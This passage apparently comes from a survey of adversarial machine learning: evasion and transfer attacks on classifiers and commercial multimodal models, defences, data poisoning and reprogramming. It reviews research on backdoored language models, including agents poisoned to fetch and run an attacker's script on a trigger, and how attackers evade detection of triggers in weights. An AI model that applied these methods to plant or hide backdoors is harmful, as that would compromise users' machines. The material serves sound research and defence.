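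Researchers are still reducing the number of queries these attacks need. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports a method that outperformed 13 earlier ones, and a variant that starts from gradients calculated on the attacker's own models. Attacks limited to fewer than 100 queries remain difficult, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), because the usual starting directions lie too far from the boundary. A service that checks for near-identical images should easily notice even a few hundred from one account.

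### Transfer, from cloud classifiers to multimodal models

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an input using a substitute model and may then send the target only that one crafted input. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the researchers generated synthetic inputs, had the target label them, trained a substitute on the labels and crafted adversarial examples against it. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of these examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that those two attacks used 800 labelled inputs each. The researchers had set up the target models on their own accounts, so they tested the companies' training services rather than a product in use.

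Transfer now works on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Attackers often start with CLIP, a family of public models that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. They pick a target picture and change the original until its embedding is close to the target's. The gradient calculation is the same as before, but the loss is now the distance between the two embeddings.

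*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images crafted this way on several CLIP models at once. One was made from an AI-generated picture of a woman, with an AI-generated picture of a man as the target. When shown the original and altered versions side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 answered that they were different people and cited their apparent genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking made similar mistakes. A screenshot of an altered image still misled reverse image search, so the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel values.

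*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog when researchers uploaded it through the ordinary websites. An example like this shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested an attack with 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three from the GPT-5.6 family. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Newer models are not clearly safer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), another attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on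 Claude 4.7.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. The usual test scores how similar the model's output is to the target and counts any score above a threshold as a success. With the threshold at 0.9, the success rate of the best attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) ranged from 3.3% on GPT-5.2 to 15.0% on a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons before it answers. The study that reported 66.7% must have used a lower threshold. Its average similarity was 54.2%, but it would have been at least 60% if two thirds of the attempts had scored 0.9 or more. Current attacks can therefore often push a description towards the target, but they seldom make it match.

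### Explanations of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space, close to every test image but so rare that ordinary test images never fall into them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to explain adversarial examples. Developers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and a nearly linear function of many features has the weakness derived above. As evidence, they noted that linear classifiers fail in the same way, and that a method that assumes linearity fools networks with so little computation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues for a rival account, but describes the linear explanation as the generally accepted one at the time.

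*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks are linear around an image. Many networks divide their input space into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. If the assumption held, a straight line from an image to its adversarial version should stay within one region or cross very few. The lines crossed many regions, usually more than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

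That seems too strong. A line can cross many pieces whose slopes are almost the same, so counting the pieces does not measure how much the slope changes. The slope does change to some extent, or PGD would have no advantage over a single step. The linear account is probably best taken as an approximation that explains why small changes add up, but not why networks give weight to patterns that people cannot see.

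Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain how a changed input alters the output in terms of features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each x, within the permitted limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. Other useful features are non-robust. A model learns both robust and non-robust features because training favours anything that predicts the label.

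The spam filter's count of meeting words is a simple example of a non-robust feature. Legitimate mail has more meeting words, so counting them helps to classify honest mail, but a spammer can easily add them. Prize words are harder for a spammer to avoid if the message is about a prize.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong class for it, and perturbed it slightly so that an ordinary network gave that wrong answer. They then relabelled the image with the wrong class, so a picture that any person would still plainly see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

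When the wrong classes were picked at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a second version, a fixed rule set the wrong class, so that every dog image, for example, was labeled as a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every normal dog a cat and do worse than guessing, but the network trained on this version was right 43.7% of the time. The perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the classes of ordinary photographs.

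This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that manipulates those features in one network will often do so in the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

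Some researchers have raised objections. Gabriel Goh found that leaked robust features could account for a little of the accuracy in the random version, although leakage cannot explain the fixed-rule result, in which the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without using non-robust features. These did not transfer to other models, and no good classifier could be trained on them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have more than one cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in any deep sense, and proposes judging a feature by whether it helps under several kinds of training.

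The two main explanations fit together fairly well. Non-robust features explain why a network relies on faint patterns, and near-linearity explains how an attacker can combine the effects of thousands of them. The experiment with mislabelled pictures is the stronger evidence, because it could easily have failed.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A defender can make gradient attacks fail without making the model more reliable. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it occurred by accident in the flat networks of the PDF experiment. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by driving the network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss vanished. When attackers used the values that the network computes just before those probabilities, the success rate returned to almost 100%.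 The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, and Brendel and colleagues found that it required perturbations of about the same size on a distilled digit classifier as on an ordinary one.

Even careful work can overstate robustness. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit classifier, trained against changes with a limit on each pixel, also resisted attacks with a limit on total (Euclidean) distance. At a distance of 2.5, projected gradient descent (PGD) with a single start left the classifier 69.2% accurate, and 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%. The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 2.4% in one run. PGD may be about the best attack that uses gradients, as conjectured, but an attack without gradients may still do far better.

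Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes the Square Attack and two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the variety of its attacks and to having no settings that a tester can get wrong. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the creators of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that most were over 10 percentage points less robust than their developers had reported.

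### Adversarial training

In adversarial training the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

find the w that minimises Σ max ℓ(f(xi + δ; w), yi)

where the maximum is over every permitted perturbation δ. For each batch of examples, the training program runs PGD on the current network to find a damaging δ, and then updates the weights as if the altered images were the training data. The weights change, as they do in poisoning, but the owner is the one changing them.

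In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks, which cut its error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But this training can leave a network defenceless against the multi-step PGD attack, so Mądry and colleagues used seven steps when training on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and PGD could still nearly halve the second figure. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses a newer robust model as a test case. That model classifies 90.06% of the 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is still below the 95.2% that normal training achieved in 2017. The corresponding ImageNet model classifies 73.1% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly.

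Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven steps multiply the computation by about eight. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained this way sometimes learned nothing and gave the same answer to every image. They made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide, giving it roughly a hundred times as many weights. This is in line with Raff and colleagues' high estimate of the computation required. Developers reduce the computation by using fewer steps. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with only three PGD steps per example, though three of them trained for 300 passes through the data. The researchers tested them with 100 steps and with AutoAttack.

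The protection works well against some transfer attacks. When Mądry and colleagues crafted images against a normally trained copy of their network, the robust network's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Images crafted against another robust copy lowered it to 64.2%, so an attacker does better with a substitute trained the same way as the target.

Adversarial training often gives weak protection against changes of a different kind from those used in training. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When an image counted as correct only if the model withstood every attack, accuracy was below random guessing. Adversarial training also does not stop reprogramming, as a later section describes.

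### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness to small perturbations, whereas adversarial training gives no guarantee because someone may always find a better attack. The model's owner makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on them, and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation can hardly affect the result, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs have almost the same distribution.

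Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter turned this into an exact bound in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the leading answer on at least a share p of noisy copies (with p above one half), then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

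The owner has to estimate p by running the model repeatedly. It takes 688 runs to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, even if every run gives the same answer, while ordinary use of the model takes one. The model must also work on heavily noisy inputs. More noise increases R, but it blurs fine detail and so makes the model less accurate.

The guarantee also covers only small changes to each value when an attacker alters the whole image. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by the same amount e produces a perturbation of length e × √150,528, or about 388e. To keep that length below the guarantee's limit of 1.16, e must be below 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. The usual ImageNet tests of adversarially trained models allow changes of up to four steps per value.

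## Poisoning: corrupted training that produces different weights

In a poisoning attack, an outsider chooses some of the training examples. The training program runs as its developer intended, but it produces weights that serve the attacker.

The attacker's problem has two levels. Let D be the honest training set and P the examples that the attacker adds. Training minimises the total loss over both:

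w*(P) = the w that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xi; w), yi) over D and P together

The attacker chooses P with this result in mind:

P* = the P that maximises A(w*(P))

Here A measures how well a set of weights serves the attacker, for example by the share of the attacker's spam that gets delivered. The attacker can choose only P, not w, so planning an attack exactly requires predicting the weights that training will produce from each candidate P. An evasion attacker has only one level to solve, because w* is already fixed.

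For most models, making that prediction requires the attacker to train a private copy repeatedly or approximate the result. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) framed the problem this way and searched for the training points that would increase the classifier's loss the most. Many attackers skip the calculation and write examples of the behaviour they want, relying on training to reproduce it, as in the language-model experiments below.

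### Poisoning the spam filter

The two-feature spam filter is simple enough to solve exactly, because its weights are just two means. If a class has n honest messages with mean m, and the attacker adds k messages at the point p, the new mean is

m′ = (n·m + k·p) / (n + k)

which rearranges to p = m′ + (n/k)(m′ − m).

Suppose a spammer wants to get the message (3, 1) delivered without rewriting it, by moving the legitimate mean from (0, 4) to (3, 2), right beside the message. If the training set has ten genuine legitimate messages and the spammer adds ten poisoned ones, the formula gives p = (3, 2) + (3, −2) = (6, 0). Each poisoned message needs six prize words, no meeting words and the label "legitimate". The spammer might manage this by opening a few mailboxes that use the filter and clicking "not spam" on the poisoned messages.

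After retraining, the score is

[(x1 − 3)² + (x2 − 2)²] − [(x1 − 4)² + x2²] = 2x1 − 4x2 − 3

The untouched message (3, 1) now scores 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, so the filter delivers it. Typical spam at (4, 0) scores 5 and is still blocked. The filter would also block copies of the poisoned messages, which score 9, even though they are labeled legitimate in its training data.

Five poisoned messages could not have moved the mean to the same place. By the formula, they would have to be at (9, −2), and an email can't contain a negative number of meeting words.

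Evasion added three words to the message without changing the rule, 8x1 − 8x2. Poisoning changes the rule instead. The old filter blocked any message with more prize words (x1) than meeting words (x2). The new one blocks a message only if x1 is greater than 2x2 + 1.5, so other spammers also benefit. It doesn't block anything that the old filter delivered, so nobody will complain about lost mail, and an owner who tests it on typical messages will find nothing wrong.

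### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by the attacker's goal for the new weights. In availability poisoning, the attacker aims to make the model so bad that people stop using it. The attack on SpamBayes, for example, used poisoned emails that were spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail.

The same trick works on the two-feature filter. Adding ten spam messages with twelve meeting words each and no prize words moves the spam mean to (2, 6), and the score becomes 4x1 + 4x2 − 24. The filter now blocks any message with more than six prize and meeting words combined, so it blocks a long agenda but delivers typical spam at (4, 0), which scores −8.

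This attack needs no false labels, because the ten messages really are spam. Researchers call such attacks clean-label, because the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give malware classifiers as an example. Attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures or another outside process labels them. The attack with messages at (6, 0) was dirty-label, because it needed ten wrong labels.

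Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls labels can add near-copies of the target to the training data with the wrong label. One clean-label method instead adds correctly labelled images that look like one class to a person but that the network represents similarly to the target. Training on these images leads the network to assign the target to that class. Availability attacks noticeably lower overall accuracy, but a targeted attack may change so few answers that overall accuracy hardly changes.

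A backdoor stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. *Diversity Matters* (2026) formally defines the dirty-label version. An attacker who may poison a share r of N training examples picks up to rN from outside a target class, applies the trigger to each, and relabels them as the target class. The attack succeeds if the trained model assigns other triggered inputs to the target class and its accuracy on clean inputs stays close to normal.

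According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. The first backdoor attack of this kind was BadNets, by Gu and colleagues in 2017, which added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. Later researchers used physical triggers, including sunglasses and earrings, against face recognition.

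A backdoor in the spam filter needs a third feature. Let x3 be the number of times a message contains some code word that honest mail never uses. The attacker gets ten ordinary legitimate messages into the training set, each with the code word added four times. The legitimate mean becomes (0, 4, 2), and the score becomes

8x1 − 8x2 − 4x3 + 4

Without the code word, only messages with equal numbers of prize and meeting words are classified differently. With six code words, the spam message (3, 1) scores −4 and gets through. Every label is correct, so this is a clean-label backdoor.

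It is also a clumsy one. If the poisoned messages raise the mean code-word count to t, the last two terms of the score become −2t·x3 + t². A message that scores 16 would get through with one code word only if t² − 2t + 16 were negative, and it never is. A larger t makes each code word subtract more from the score, but it also raises the score of all mail without one. A neural network can avoid this trade-off because it is not limited to one straight boundary.

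Vassilev and colleagues list three real incidents. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after Twitter users began poisoning it. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier. Others submitted near-duplicates of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, so the attackers didn't have to break into a training pipeline.

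### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller and more carefully chosen data to train it to follow instructions. Outsiders can influence pretraining more easily because anyone can publish a web page.

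In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently, and some of the smaller sizes also on half or double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

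Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test for it, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

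With 250 documents, models of every size passed that mark, with increases of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without any post-training. Gibberish is probably also among the easiest behaviors to plant, since the model only has to break down. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into a product.

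### A backdoor that runs a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and followed it through post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out requests by writing shell commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

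The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear on Anthropic's machines without an attacker planting it.

They also wrote the poison in two ways. Demonstrations were made-up conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the rule as a fact. Declarations worked far better. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, they succeeded on 92.7% of test requests after post-training, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. Success with declarations rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

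For these percentages, Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one answer. They chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The command appeared at least once for 92.7% of requests, but in 50.9% of individual answers. With the rare-string trigger, the figures are 10.5% of requests and 1.8% of answers.

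The backdoor worked repeatedly on a minority of requests and hardly ever on the rest. In one run with the rare string, 3.96% of answers contained the command. If every request had carried that same risk on every attempt, about 73% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20.0% did.

The gap between the triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the requests also differed. Requests in the file-path test were about setting up machines, and one published example asks the agent to do so "using the remote setup script". For the rare string, the researchers removed requests to download or install anything. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to a setup request, so some of the gap may come from the requests.

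The poisoned agents never produced the command on one set of ordinary shell tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of answers on another. Neither set consisted of set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how far the file-path backdoor depends on the word "anthropic". Agents trained without poison never produced the command, so the poison was the cause.

### Whether the number or the share matters

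In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their share of the training data. 250 documents were enough to poison both their smallest model and their largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had usually described poisoning by the share of data an attacker controls. That implied large models were safer, because even 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than most attackers could plant.

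They found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether those examples made up 0.1% of the data, 5%, or a share in between. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

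A plausible explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. In the spam filter, by contrast, poisoned and honest messages are averaged into the same mean, and ten poisoned messages among a thousand honest ones would hardly move it.

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made an agent issue a hidden tool call, and a run counted as successful if this happened at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half the data was poison, so 250 is not a universal threshold. Success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so these runs are weaker evidence about the effect of the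 share than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, which covered a hundredfold range.

Hu and colleagues' results with smaller doses also support this. Their five runs with 250 documents all ended with a success rate of zero. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 answers contained the command. The number of documents alone doesn't predict their results either. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed widely, so much of the variation may be chance.

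Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, which resembles BadNets, they put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The resulting network called a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 a "7" only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without patches, the rate rose to 60.5%.

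With the first training set, a network could fit the data by labelling every digit from 0 to 4 a "7" and ignoring the patch. The added images prevented this, because the patch was now the only thing that distinguished a 3 labelled "7" from a 3 labelled "3". Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression whose output is the sum of u, for the task, and v, for the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both, so fitting them requires only that u + v = 1, which doesn't determine either value. Clean examples contain only the task, so fitting them as well requires that u = 0 and therefore v = 1.

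Raising the share of poisoned data can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a second model on them with the name "Michael" as the trigger. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the second model's rate of German answers to prompts naming Michael peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. The rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* likewise found that benign data keeps a backdoor conditional. With too little of it, the unwanted behaviour also appears without the trigger, which makes it easy to detect.

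All of this concerns backdoors. General damage to a model does depend on the share, as Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

In the spam filter example, the exponent a is 2. If a share ε of the legitimate class is poison at p, the mean moves by ε(p − m), and its average squared distance from the honest messages grows by ε²|p − m|². With p = (6, 0) and m = (0, 4), |p − m|² is 52, so one poisoned message among eleven adds 0.43, and ten among twenty add 13. The growth is quadratic because the honest mean minimizes this distance, and a small step away from a minimum increases it very little. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model behaves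 this way.

The language models' exponents, however, were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because much of what a model learns depends on rare examples. They solve a simplified regression in which a parameter q sets how common extreme examples are. When every feature has plenty of clean data, that data dilutes the poison and the exponent a is 2 − 2/q. When each feature has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can overwhelm them, and a is q/(q + 2). For q = 2, these exponents are 1 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, removing 99% of the poison still leaves a tenth of the damage.

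The theory doesn't directly cover backdoors, and its link to real pretraining depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave open. But a trigger looks like the extreme case of a feature with too little clean data, because only the poisoned examples contain it. That fits with a backdoor depending mainly on the number of poisoned documents, while the model's overall quality depends on their share of the training data.

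### Whether backdoors survive post-training

Hu and colleagues post-trained their agents in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers), and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path backdoor succeeded on 30.2% of requests after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective because it taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands.

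Other studies found that later training on clean data removes or weakens backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning made models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. In a test with 0.5% poison, subsequent preference training on clean data deactivated the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor also faded slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

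The results probably differ because clean training is sometimes directly relevant to the planted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning* and Hu and colleagues took their preference data from the same collection of conversations about harmful requests. Those conversations train a model to refuse such requests, which the first backdoor prevented, but they have little to do with shell commands.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions without any trigger, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a model of 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Smaller models kept more of the effect, up to about 40% at 65 million parameters. Hu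 and colleagues found instead that larger models were more vulnerable at the end of post-training. Extending either trend to commercial models would be unsafe, because they are far larger than any in these experiments.

### Whether planted text reaches the training set

Most of these experiments put poison directly into the training data. Hu and colleagues, for example, added theirs to FineWeb, a collection of already-filtered web text. A real attacker would have to get text onto web pages and past the filters.

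Graf and colleagues estimated the chances that poisoned comments posted on other people's websites would end up in training data. They took pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, and replaced existing comments with poison, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training set.

1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
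2. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Three sets of filters then passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall.

Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for lower odds, and they consider this feasible with automated posting.

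The estimate overstates the attacker's work by including the 97% of pages that have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the archive captured them all. But the estimate also leaves out some difficulties. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and the simulation had no moderators or spam filters. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments on long pages would have the same effect as 250 documents written to poison a model.

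Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. Random characters of the kind used to create a gibberish backdoor survived in 1.2% of documents. In poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of the kind of poison that worked with 250 documents, but leaves most of the kind that instruction tuning largely undid. Hu and colleagues' declarations might survive both rewriting and instruction tuning, since they are ordinary prose and the file path looks harmless, but nobody has yet tested them against rewriting.

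It is also difficult to filter out poison by measuring its effect on accuracy. An early defence for spam filters left out any training message that made the filter less accurate. A developer could not use this defence in pretraining, because it would mean repeating pretraining for every document. It would also miss a good backdoor, which doesn't reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

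### What the poisoned weights contain

Several groups have looked for the trigger inside poisoned networks using Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A few trigger words make these models switch language.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) copied internal activations between runs with and without the trigger to find which parts of the network mattered. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the early layers detected the trigger, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. The trigger then acted through components the model already used to represent the output language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a nine-token Latin trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model and also found that the early layers detected it. In the middle layers,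 however, the signal travelled separately from the model's ordinary representation of language, so a defender looking there for signs of French would miss it.

These findings are compatible if poisoning mainly teaches the model to detect the trigger and connect it to a mechanism the model already has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this reading. It broke the activations down into simpler features and found separate ones for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on, and producing the switch. A backdoor of this kind adds little to the model, which may be one reason why so few documents can install it. Poisoning has to add more when the backdoor runs a particular command from a particular address, because the model can't already do that.

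A defender may be able to find the trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that picks out one of the trigger's tokens from the whole vocabulary, using only the fine-tuned model's weights. It requires no training data and no prior suspicion of a backdoor. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by keeping part of the network out of the fine-tuning and filling that part with noise. This reduced detection to 0 of 16 models, although the trigger still ranked first at some individual places in the weights. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models filled with noise. Searching the weights cannot reveal an evasion attack, because the attack does not change them.

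## Reprogramming: the same weights put to a new task

Reprogramming, like evasion, leaves the weights alone, but the attacker wants right answers to a new task.

Elsayed and colleagues define the attack with two functions, one on each side of the model. The model computes f(x; w*), and the attacker wants to compute a different function g on inputs z, which may look nothing like x. The first function, h_in, converts z into something the model accepts. The second, h_out, is the label map, which converts the model's output into an answer to the attacker's question. The attack works to the extent that

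h_out( f( h_in(z); w* ) ) = g(z)

The attacker can adjust h_in and h_out but not w*.

The attacker needs the right answers only for a set of practice examples. They use these examples to find an adversarial program, which is a fixed addition to every input. They can then add the same program to new inputs whose answers they don't know.

Read literally, the definition is too broad because it puts no limit on h_in. An attacker could solve the whole task in h_in and send the model a photograph whose label stands for the answer, so that the model contributed nothing. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, describe both functions in the original experiments as simple and requiring little computation, and the definition needs some limit of that kind.

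### Counting squares with a photograph classifier

Elsayed and colleagues began with the task of counting white squares in a picture. One of their targets was Inception V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each picture was 36 by 36 pixels and had one to ten squares placed at random among 16 possible positions.

Inception V3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so the small picture fills about 1.4% of the input. The adversarial program fills the rest, as a frame:

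P = tanh(θ ⊙ M)

Here θ holds one adjustable number for each pixel and colour channel. M is a mask, with 0 in the centre and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies θ and M entry by entry. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range the network expects for pixels. The complete input is X = Z + P, where Z is the small picture on a blank full-size background.

The label map assigns the first ten ImageNet labels, which have nothing to do with counting, to the numbers one to ten. "White shark" means three squares, and "ostrich" means ten.

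They found θ by minimising

−log Prob(the label that stands for y, given X) + λ|θ|²

over practice pictures with a known count y. The first term shrinks as the network gives the right label a higher probability, and the second discourages large values of θ to reduce overfitting. The gradient calculation is the one used in evasion, except that the attacker adds up the loss over many pictures and moves the program to lower it. For Inception V3 this took 100,000 steps with 200 pictures in each.

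Using the finished program takes very little work:

1. Place a new picture in the centre of the frame.
2. Send the result to the classifier.
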